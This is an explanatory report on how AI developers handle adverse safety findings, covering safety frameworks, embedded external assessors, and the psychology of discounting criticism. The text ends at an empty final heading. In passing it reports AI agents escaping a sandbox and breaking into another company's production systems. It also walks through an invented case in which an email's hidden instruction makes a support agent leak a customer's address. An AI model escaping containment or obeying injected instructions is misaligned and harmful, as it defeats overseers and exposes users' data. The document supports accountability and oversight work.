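# How AI Developers Absorb or Dismiss Adverse Safety Findings About Their Own Systems

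## What an adverse safety finding is, and how to tell whether it was absorbed

AI developers are companies that train large AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They sell access to these models, use them in their own research, and test them for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour. The tests sometimes show that a model helps users with things it should refuse, or that it can escape the sandbox (the isolated computing environment) in which its developer tests it. They may also show that monitoring software misses behaviour it was built to detect.

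An adverse finding is a recorded result or observation suggesting that a system or its safeguards are less safe than the developer assumed or said. The developer usually decides how to respond, and that decision can affect its finances, deadlines and reputation. The developer has *absorbed* a finding when the finding reached someone with authority, changed a decision or received a reasoned answer, and led to a remedy that someone else checked. It has *dismissed* a finding when it ignored it or rejected it for reasons unrelated to whether it is true and serious. Many cases fall between the two.

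### Where findings come from

A developer's own staff can examine the most evidence, including unreleased versions, training records and logs of what a model did, but they also have the most to lose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which the company that wants to release a model also judges whether it is safe enough, and safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Internal tests can also be too weak, which can make a model look safer than it is. According to the change log for its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reported in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best attempt. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its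 models.

Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developer learns of faults before others find them. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but a week without one proves much less, because the result depends on how skilled the attackers were and where they looked. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no consensus on what such an exercise should cover or how to assess it. Most testing is in English, and many exercises test only the model, not the larger product around it.

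External evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety work. Most of them reach the model through an API, the interface that customers' software also uses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that this access reveals little about how a developer monitors and confines the models it runs in-house. Evaluators have only recently been given deeper access. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. An embedded assessor is someone who works inside a developer in this way, under agreed terms of access and publication.

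Even an assessor working inside the company may see only part of the evidence. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI after internal models had escaped their sandbox and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave a large share of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

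Employees notice things that no test measures, such as a deadline cutting an evaluation short or alerts going unread. But each of them sees only part of the company, and fear for their jobs can keep them quiet.

An incident is the hardest kind of finding to dispute, because the failure actually happened. But it comes late, and it shows only the route that failure took, when there may be others. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, provide much of the same information with less harm.

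Academics, independent security researchers and ordinary users are the most numerous observers and the freest to publish, but they mostly see the released product. They cannot examine models that a company keeps for internal use, and they cannot tell what conditions the company tested under or whether it softened a bad result.

### System cards and safety frameworks

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, and that cards often omit details of method. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites work in which no model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. So when a card contains no bad news, the testers may have found none, or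 the developer may have left it out.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy saying which test results require which safeguards, delays or halts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of them set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the key part of these policies as "if-then commitments", under which the developer takes a given step if a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability.

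Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability stays unreleased until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model needed no step-by-step human direction: given suitable tools, it could discover new weaknesses in many strongly defended systems and turn them into working attacks.

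A framework is useful because it fixes the consequence of a result before anyone knows the result. But the same company writes the framework, interprets it and can amend it, and vague wording weakens it further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down a policy that calls for red-teaming at a "relatively high frequency" but names no interval by which a test could be judged late.

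### What a developer can do with a finding

Seven responses are open to a developer:

- Fix the fault. The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the developers addressed them before the models came out.
- Delay. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names two developments behind its concern: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level.
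- Withdraw the system, or never release it. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", a phrase that heads CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.
- Accept the risk with stated reasons. Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, which explains why it went ahead with its models.
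- Dispute the finding, for instance by showing that the test measured something other than the danger in question.
- Change the threshold, so that the same result no longer triggers the same duty.
- Ignore it.

A changed threshold is often the hardest of these for an outsider to judge. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse and lengthened the interval to six months, saying that rushing makes testing worse. That may well be right, but the longer interval also made the next round less likely to be late.

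A larger example began on February 10, 2026, when Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy, dropping that threshold and keeping a higher one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, note that crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, and that the company no longer commits to producing one.

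The order of events raises the suspicion that Anthropic moved the threshold because of a difficult test result. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Anthropic's stated reason was that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would trigger very burdensome duties or a pause. That is a fair reason, but in giving it Anthropic also admitted that the old rules could have biased its judgement of its own test results.

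### Five questions to put to any case

1. Did someone record the finding? A useful record gives the date, the version of the model, what the tester did and what happened. Without it nobody can later show that the warning came before the launch.
2. Did it reach someone who could stop the work? Titles can mislead here. At OpenAI, under the April 2025 version of its framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A finding that has got as far as the advisers has not yet reached anyone who can decide.
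3. Did it change a decision or draw a reasoned answer? A reasoned answer addresses the particular finding and gives grounds that somebody could contest. A statement that the company takes safety seriously is no answer.
4. Did someone other than the fixer check the remedy? People who write a fix tend to test it against the failure they had in mind when they wrote it.
5. Can outsiders learn of it? Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, listing the recommendations still outstanding, and that the developer publish a follow-up saying which ones it will adopt.

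The questions about authority, decisions and checking restate what it means to absorb a finding. The record lets people answer those three questions, and making it public lets outsiders answer them too. A developer can absorb a finding in secret, but outsiders then have no grounds for believing that it did. A developer that accepts a risk and explains why has responded to the finding without absorbing it, because the fault is still there.

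Findings can also be wrong. Benchmark questions may have leaked into a model's training data, so that the score reflects memory, or an AI agent that analyses logs may misread them. A developer that reruns the test, fails to reproduce the result and shows its working has rejected the finding properly. A rejection is a dismissal if the stated reason wouldn't matter to someone who cared only about whether the finding is true and how bad it is. Such a person would care that the tester used a version without the safeguards that customers get, but not that the tester has a grudge or that the launch is days away. A developer that rejects a finding for an irrelevant reason has dismissed it even if the finding later proves false, because it would have treated a true finding the same way.

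An invented case shows how to use the questions together. A developer is about to release an AI agent that answers customers' support emails. A contractor on the red team hides an instruction in an email, and the agent copies another customer's home address into its reply. The contractor logs the date, the model version and all forty variants of the attack tried, eleven of which worked. The report goes to the head of deployment, who has the power to hold the release and holds it for nine days. Two engineers write a filter, rerun the forty variants, find that all of them now fail, and close the case. The developer writes in the system card that experts red-teamed the agent extensively.

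This finding meets three of the five criteria: it was recorded, it reached someone who could stop the release, and it changed a decision. It doesn't meet the other two, because only the two engineers tested the filter and no outsider can learn of the fault. The developer has therefore not absorbed the finding, though everyone involved acted in good faith and would probably say that it had. The lack of an independent test could matter a great deal, because the engineers wrote the filter with the forty known attacks for reference, and a new attack in Portuguese might get through.

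### What older professions can and cannot show

Most AI findings are too recent for anyone to know their outcome. Other occupations have longer records, and several practise professional self-regulation, in which members set the occupation's standards and discipline one another. AI developers do something similar when they write their own frameworks, test their own models and, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, assess each other's systems.

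Trouble arises here, as in other industries, when experts judge their own work or the work of people who pay them, and those who bear the risk cannot check it. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, in which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns under a system that let Boeing certify too much of its own work. They also cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

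These records overrepresent disasters, because a catastrophe is documented at length and a warning heeded in time may leave almost no record. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after one such catastrophe, in 1937, when a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people.

The comparison with AI has weaknesses. A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, but AI engineers don't need a licence to practise. Accountants can check a company's books against agreed standards, whereas evaluators of AI systems mostly work under one-off, confidential contracts and use different methods. AI products also change fast and spread into many sectors at once. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

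OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* raises a related difficulty about safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. It treats them as something to aspire to, and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. A developer has an interest in keeping expectations modest, but the pace of change that Brundage and colleagues describe also suggests that this rigor is hard to achieve.

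The older professions' lessons about people and money should therefore apply to AI developers better than their procedures do. An auditor who depends on a client has a reason to go easy on it, whatever the client makes. A yearly inspection, however, may suit a plant that changes slowly, but an AI developer could release and replace several models between visits.

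## Why insiders discount criticism of their own work

Money is only part of the reason people resist bad news about their work. Psychologists have found similar resistance in students guessing the dates of historical events, even though the students could earn a small bonus by listening. Several effects seem to be involved, and a remedy for one may not work on another.

### Criticism from outsiders

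People tend to take criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a fellow member, a pattern called the intergroup sensitivity effect. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) ran three experiments on it in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*. In the standard design, all participants read the same criticism of their group, but some believe a fellow member made it and others believe an outsider did. Because the wording is identical, any difference in reaction must come from who they think made the criticism.

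People may discount outsiders' criticism more because they doubt the critics' motives than because they assume outsiders know less. Hornsey tested the role of knowledge by having some Australian participants read criticism from a foreigner who had lived in Australia for several years. *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (University of Queensland, 2004) reports that these foreigners met just as much defensiveness as those who had never visited. Participants were less defensive towards critics they thought were trying to be constructive, and they more readily believed this of Australians than of foreigners.

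If a developer objects that an external evaluator doesn't understand its systems, the evaluator may respond by spending more time inside the company. That should improve the evidence, but Hornsey's results suggest it may not make the developer more receptive to the evaluator's criticism.

Wounded pride may also be only part of the cause. Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006), in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups*, found that British participants, who had no stake, also preferred criticism of Australians to come from Australians, so there seems to be a social convention about who may criticise whom. If so, an evaluator whom the developer has publicly invited to find fault might provoke less resentment than an uninvited one, though these experiments did not test that.

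Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, point out that most of the classic studies had too few participants to give reliable results. Later work suggests that the effect is real, though its size is uncertain. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) replicated it among African American, European American and Latinx American students. Liang et al. (2021), in *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, studied the effect in company mergers. They also describe earlier experiments in which groups answered outside criticism with counter-arguments, which reduced their own productivity.

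Insiders can also discount criticism from fellow employees. In *Keeping it in-house*, Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues (2005) found that people judged a group member's criticism less appropriate when the member voiced it to outsiders.

### How far people move toward advice

Researchers measure how much people listen with a simple experiment. A participant estimates a number, sees someone else's estimate, and may then revise the first one. The weight on advice is the share of the distance that the participant moves:

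weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. If the two people are about equally well informed, the usual benchmark is 0.5, because averaging two imperfect estimates tends to cancel some of their errors.

Most people give other people's advice less weight than their own opinion. Yaniv and Kleinberger called this egocentric discounting in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000). In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Yaniv asked 30 students to date 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. Each student saw guesses from earlier students, who were about as accurate, and could revise their own. On a scale where 0.5 means equal weight, the students gave the other guesses an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Using the true dates,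 Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

Across 129 data sets with 17,296 participants, people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be lower, since studies that found less advice-taking may be missing from the record.

Suppose a developer's team estimates that attacks on its AI agent succeed 2% of the time, and an auditor puts the rate at 20%. If the team gives the auditor's figure a weight of 0.39, it revises its estimate to 2 + 0.39 × (20 − 2), or about 9%. Averaging the two figures would give 11%. If the developer's safety framework halts a release at 10%, the product would ship under the team's revised estimate but not under the average.

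The team in the example may end up below even 9%. In a second experiment, with 48 students, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from each student's own guess. The better-informed half gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 but distant advice only 0.17, while the less-informed half gave distant advice 0.49. Engineers who built a system are well informed about it, and an alarming finding is usually far from what they believed. At a weight of 0.17, the team would end up at about 5%.

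Averages can also hide the fact that many people don't compromise at all. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies, separating the choice to decline, adopt or compromise from the size of any compromise. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies participants more often declined the advice outright. They seldom adopted it in full. An average shift of 39% could therefore come from a developer that moves 39% of the way on every finding, or from one that accepts some findings and rejects the rest.

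In Yaniv's explanation, people discount someone else's estimate because they can recall the reasons for their own but can't see the reasons behind the other, so their own looks better supported. This doesn't involve vanity, and it would also explain why people who know more discount more, since they can recall more reasons. If an auditor gives a team a figure of 20% without the reasons behind it, the team weighs that figure against everything it remembers about building the safeguards.

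A good reputation helps an adviser, but Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form opinions of advisers quickly and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. In the pooled results, people gave a weight of 0.48 to advice from advisers who seemed good and 0.32 to advice from those who seemed poor. Advisers they knew nothing particular about got 0.37, which was not reliably different from the weight for poor ones. A new evaluator may therefore start with little more credibility than a bad one, and a single false alarm could badly damage its reputation.

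### Unwelcome results get a second look

Unlike participants in the experiments on advice, developers usually have a reason to hope for one answer over another. They may therefore be prone to motivated scepticism, the habit of examining unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence.

In 1992, Peter Ditto and David Lopez used a fake medical test to show that people need more evidence to accept a conclusion they don't want. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes the experiment. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some that the strip would turn green if they had it, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who had been told that green meant they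 were healthy waited much longer before accepting the result.

The two researchers also had participants judge a student's intelligence from a stack of cards, most of them unfavourable. Participants could stop once they had decided. Those who disliked the student stopped sooner than those who liked the student, who kept turning over cards in search of something favourable.

People in these experiments could bias their results just by choosing when to stop looking, without lying or misreading a card. A safety team can do the same with reruns. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time. If the team runs it once and accepts the result, a dangerous model gets through 20% of the time. If the team instead reruns the test after a fail, up to three runs in all, and releases the model if any run passes, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the runs are independent. Each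 rerun may have a sensible justification, such as a suspected bug in the test, but the team biases the result by looking for bugs only after a fail.

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of goal that can drive motivated reasoning: an accuracy goal, the wish to be right, and a directional goal, the wish to reach a particular conclusion. One person can have both, so a team can care sincerely about safety and still hope that the model passes. The review suggests that conclusions touching on people's identity are especially likely to trigger biased reasoning. Someone who joined a developer to make AI safe might therefore find it harder to accept that a safeguard has failed.

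### Financial ties

After a series of American accounting scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Under this "moral seduction theory", an auditor can sign a false statement without taking a bribe or knowing it is false, because the auditor has come to believe that the client's accounts are acceptable.

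*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared participants' public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party shifted both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. This suggests that participants believed what they said, because their private judgements should have been more accurate if they had been misstating their views to please their side.

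Insiders who discount criticism of their own work may sincerely believe what they say. For example, a developer's chief scientist who says under oath that a model is safe may believe it. If insiders are sincere, telling them to be honest or punishing them for lying won't do much to correct their bias.

Researchers disagree about how inescapable the bias is. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in 1997 that it was "psychologically impossible" for auditors to stay objective under the existing arrangements. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* found that participants playing auditors showed the bias, but that it disappeared when they belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to conform to the group's goals.

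Both sets of results can be right, because ties to a client bias an auditor, but ties to other auditors may reduce that bias, depending on what those auditors expect. An embedded assessor who spends six months among the developer's engineers may come to share their view of the product, unless the assessor also has colleagues elsewhere who will read the report critically.

Accountants' reaction to this research is a small example of its subject. One critic, Nelson, argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reforming and that the auditing industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's to defend a profitable system. Nelson's request for more data was not unreasonable in itself, but a profession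 that benefits from delay has an incentive to support it.

### Lucky escapes and other people's failures

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) shows why people often don't learn from near misses. Participants read about a manager who skipped some checks before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another a design flaw caused trouble but luck saved the mission, and in a third the same flaw ruined it. Participants rated the manager about as well after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and worse after the failure, though the manager had made the same decisions each time.

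In a second exercise, participants steered a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on through bad weather. Those who knew that earlier drives in such weather had ended without damage drove on more often. They had the same information as everyone else about how likely damage was, but the earlier drives made the risk feel smaller.

If an AI agent tries to leave its sandbox and fails only because someone had misconfigured the network that day, its developer can log the event as proof that containment works or as proof that it nearly failed. A team that chooses the first reading often enough is moving towards normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal.

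Actual failures teach less than one might hope, at least to the people responsible. Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 heart surgeons over ten years and more than 6,500 operations with a new technique. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures. With colleagues it was the other way round: they learned more from the failures than from the successes. (Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies. This paper was not among them.)

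The study's explanation is that people tend to blame their own failures on circumstances, such as a very sick patient, and other people's failures on what those people did. Only the second kind of explanation suggests doing anything differently. The study is observational, so it can't establish the cause as firmly as an experiment could, but its subjects were experienced professionals with lives at stake. It suggests that a detailed account of a failure at one AI company might do more good at its competitors than at the company itself, if the company publishes it.

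### When discounting is reasonable

Insiders often know more than their critics. They may know that an evaluator tested an outdated version, or that a second safeguard would have caught the attack. People with better information should give criticism less weight, so discounting it is not in itself a sign of bias.

If the insider's and the adviser's estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is the insider's error variance (the average squared error) divided by the sum of the two variances. *Context of advice* uses the same reasoning to argue that an adviser who is at least as accurate as the listener deserves at least half the weight. A team whose typical error is half the adviser's has a quarter of the variance, so it should give the advice a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

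Yaniv's first experiment allows a rough check of whether superior knowledge explains the discounting. The better-informed students had an average error of 46.3 years and the advisers one of 49.6. If those figures stand in for typical errors, the students should have given the advice a weight of about 0.47. They gave it 0.20. The less-informed students, with an average error of 66 years, should have given about 0.64 and gave 0.33. The better-informed students were therefore right to listen less than the others did, but both groups listened about half as much as they should have. (Yaniv's own estimate of the best weight, 0.44 overall, implies a smaller gap.)

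Pairs of people also give advice less weight than individuals do. This isn't necessarily groupthink, because Schultze et al. (2019) argue that groups should give the same advice less weight, as their judgement already combines several people's opinions. If each opinion counts equally, a group of three should give one adviser's opinion a weight of a quarter. That argument is weaker for a team whose members all relied on the same test, since they will share its errors.

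Another defence of discounting advice is that laboratory experiments are unusually safe. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that participants bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting the wrong person can do serious harm. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* makes a similar evolutionary argument that favouring our own beliefs to some extent makes sense because other people may try to mislead us. A developer might reasonably wonder whether an evaluator wants publicity. That suspicion justifies caution about an unsupported figure from a stranger, but much less caution about an attack that the developer can rerun in an afternoon.

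Even the benchmark of 0.5 can be too low. Suppose the team's 2% came from one successful attack in 50 tries, and the auditor's 20% from 100 in 500, on the same version with the same kinds of attack. Pooling the tries gives 101 in 550, or 18.4%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.91 on the auditor's figure. A team that averaged the two figures would look open-minded, but its estimate of 11% would be far too low.

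Telling reasonable discounting from bias is hard in a single case. Hutmacher and colleagues treat it as one of the field's open questions, because a person may reject evidence out of a wish for some other answer, or because it contradicts a great deal of earlier evidence. Three things would help to separate them:

- **Whether the objection goes away when someone meets it.** If the team's complaint is that the auditor tested an old version, a rerun on the current one should settle the matter. A team that then finds a new complaint probably had another reason for resisting.
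- **Whether the team treats good news the same way.** A team that distrusts small samples should also distrust a small sample in which nothing went wrong. Its records would show how often it reran passes and how often it reran fails.
- **Whether the discount proves right over time.** Once later tests have settled a few dozen disputes, the developer can calculate how far it should have moved each time and compare that with how far it did move. A reasonable discount will sometimes be too large and sometimes too small. A biased one will usually be too large when the news was bad.

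The last check is the strongest because it doesn't depend on guessing what anyone was thinking, but it requires a written record of the team's estimate before and after the team heard from the critic.

### From the laboratory to the company

No published experiment seems to measure how AI developers' staff weigh outside criticism. The closest thing to one is Anthropic's admission about the threshold it dropped, but that concerned a company's incentives, not how much those incentives affected anyone's judgement.

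Most advice experiments use one-off, anonymous exchanges of numbers. An engineer who receives an evaluator's report can ask questions, look at the logs and try the attack, which should reduce the problem Yaniv identified, that people can't see the reasons behind an adviser's opinion. But the engineer also has a deadline, a reputation and perhaps shares in the company, unlike the students in the experiments.

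Evidence from outside the laboratory, including the case of the heart surgeons, suggests that these effects persist when the stakes are higher. Yaniv cites another example from genetic counselling, where people's intentions about having children before seeing a counsellor were the best predictor of what they decided afterwards. It is reasonable to expect discounting at AI developers too, but the 0.39 weight is an average for participants in a psychology experiment, and a particular safety team could be well above or below it.

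### What reduces discounting

Two obvious remedies, adding more advisers and paying people for accuracy, do little. Yaniv et al. (2012) note that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two of them or eight. The weights did differ in studies that paid for accuracy, but the difference was no longer reliable once researchers accounted for other features of the studies.

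Concrete wording seems to make criticism easier to accept. In an experiment with 76 participants, criticism from outsiders provoked less hostility when it described specific behaviour than when it made general statements about the group. "Eleven of forty attacks extracted a customer's address" should therefore provoke less hostility than "the company is careless with privacy", and it is easier to check.

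Giving reasons may also help. Cognition and Culture proposes that argument evolved partly to overcome excessive distrust of what other people say, because a listener who can examine the reasons doesn't have to rely on trust. An evaluator that supplies the attack and instructions for running it gives the developer's engineers a reason they can test themselves.

People give more weight to advice from someone with credentials. In the pooled studies, they responded to how good the adviser seemed, and the adviser's actual accuracy had no detectable separate effect. People may therefore pay too much attention to weak findings from well-known researchers and too little to good findings from unknown ones.

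KC, Staats and Gino found that surgeons learned more from their own failures if they had also had successes or seen colleagues fail. A developer could therefore have its teams study other companies' incidents before they review their own.

Taking away people's own opinion produced the most striking improvement in accuracy. Yaniv et al. asked participants to estimate the calories in foods such as an orange, using other people's estimates. Some participants knew the food and could form their own view first. Others were "blindfolded", meaning they saw only the other people's estimates and didn't know what the food was. In all three studies, the blindfolded participants were more accurate but less confident. *Context of advice* likewise reports that people combine estimates well when none of them is their own.

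A developer can't keep the engineers who built a safeguard from knowing which results are their own, but it can have someone else combine the results. In the earlier example, a person who had produced neither the 2% nor the 20% figure would receive both sets of logs, without being told which was the company's, and would set the figure given to whoever decides on the release.

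## Agreeing the terms on which outsiders test and publish

Before testing begins, a developer and an external evaluator agree on what the evaluator may examine, whom it may question and what the public may read afterwards. These terms partly determine whether the evaluator finds a problem. If they were restrictive enough, the developer would rarely have to dispute an adverse finding, because the evaluator could not have made it.

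The most detailed public example is a programme that OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from four organisations are to work with the company as embedded assessors. The organisations are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models as they compute. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms publicly, so outsiders can compare those terms with what OpenAI promised.

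### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

OpenAI chose the four organisations, and it can also turn down individuals. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team beforehand and may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Those are good reasons to refuse someone access to a company's unreleased work. But a developer could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic, and researchers who hope to be approved again have a reason to be cautious in their criticism. There is no sign that OpenAI has used the power in this way.

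According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and workspace. METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident in the summer of 2026, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000 in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

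Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but OpenAI might still buy Goodfire, which gives Goodfire a financial interest in OpenAI's good opinion.

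An evaluator that takes no money still needs the developer to give it access. In a footnote to its investigation, METR says its staff knew their work might give developers a reason not to call in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions. The worry was public-spirited, since the public would learn less if developers stopped inviting outsiders, but it could still affect a report much as an auditor's fear of losing a client would.

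### What the evaluator may examine

The scope of the Hugging Face investigation ruled out several possible findings in advance. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period in scope as June 26 to July 13, 2026, which included the attack itself. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's internal investigation, and its plans for fixing the problem. The investigators could therefore report what the AI agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had responded adequately.

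They also had no access to the main model involved, as Charnock and colleagues noted, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again. They had to work from about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents and a message board where agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. With three people over six days, they had at most 18 person-days on site.

Access improved as the work went on. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. After the investigators questioned in their first report how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited them back. When they pointed out in their second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. METR says this greatly strengthened its report. Evaluators who put a limitation in writing may therefore have some chance of getting the developer to fix it, at least when the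 developer wants the report to be credible.

The November agreements extend further back, into training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this matters because evaluators often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release, while the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development.

Each organisation has its own subject:

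- **Apollo** planned to send six people for four months to test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
- **METR** is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Within that run and the agreed access, it sets its own priorities. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
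- **Transluce** has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). It can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.
- **Goodfire** is to analyse the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training.

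Apollo's list follows OpenAI's approach. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that can be checked against evidence, and builds its safety cases from such claims. Starting from claims makes it clear what would count as an adverse finding. But it also focuses attention on dangers the developer has already thought of, so METR's freedom to set its own priorities is a useful complement.

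Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Without that information, readers could not tell whether an evaluator that reported no problems had been allowed to look for them.

### Which employees may talk

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

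Under a second restriction, Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer whom OpenAI has not approved mentions to an assessor that nobody read the monitoring alerts one weekend. The assessor can't pursue the subject without telling OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, the assessor needs other evidence, such as the alert logs, and OpenAI controls access to those too. Readers of the final report might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

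There is a fair argument for attestation, since one employee's remark can be mistaken or out of date and a formal statement gives readers something to hold the company to. But the procedure alerts the employer that somebody has talked. Employees have recent reason for caution. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had dismissed staff involved in the Hugging Face investigation. An assessor who could search internal messages would depend less on employees' willingness to speak, but according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, none of the four organisations has access to Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use.

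### What the public may read

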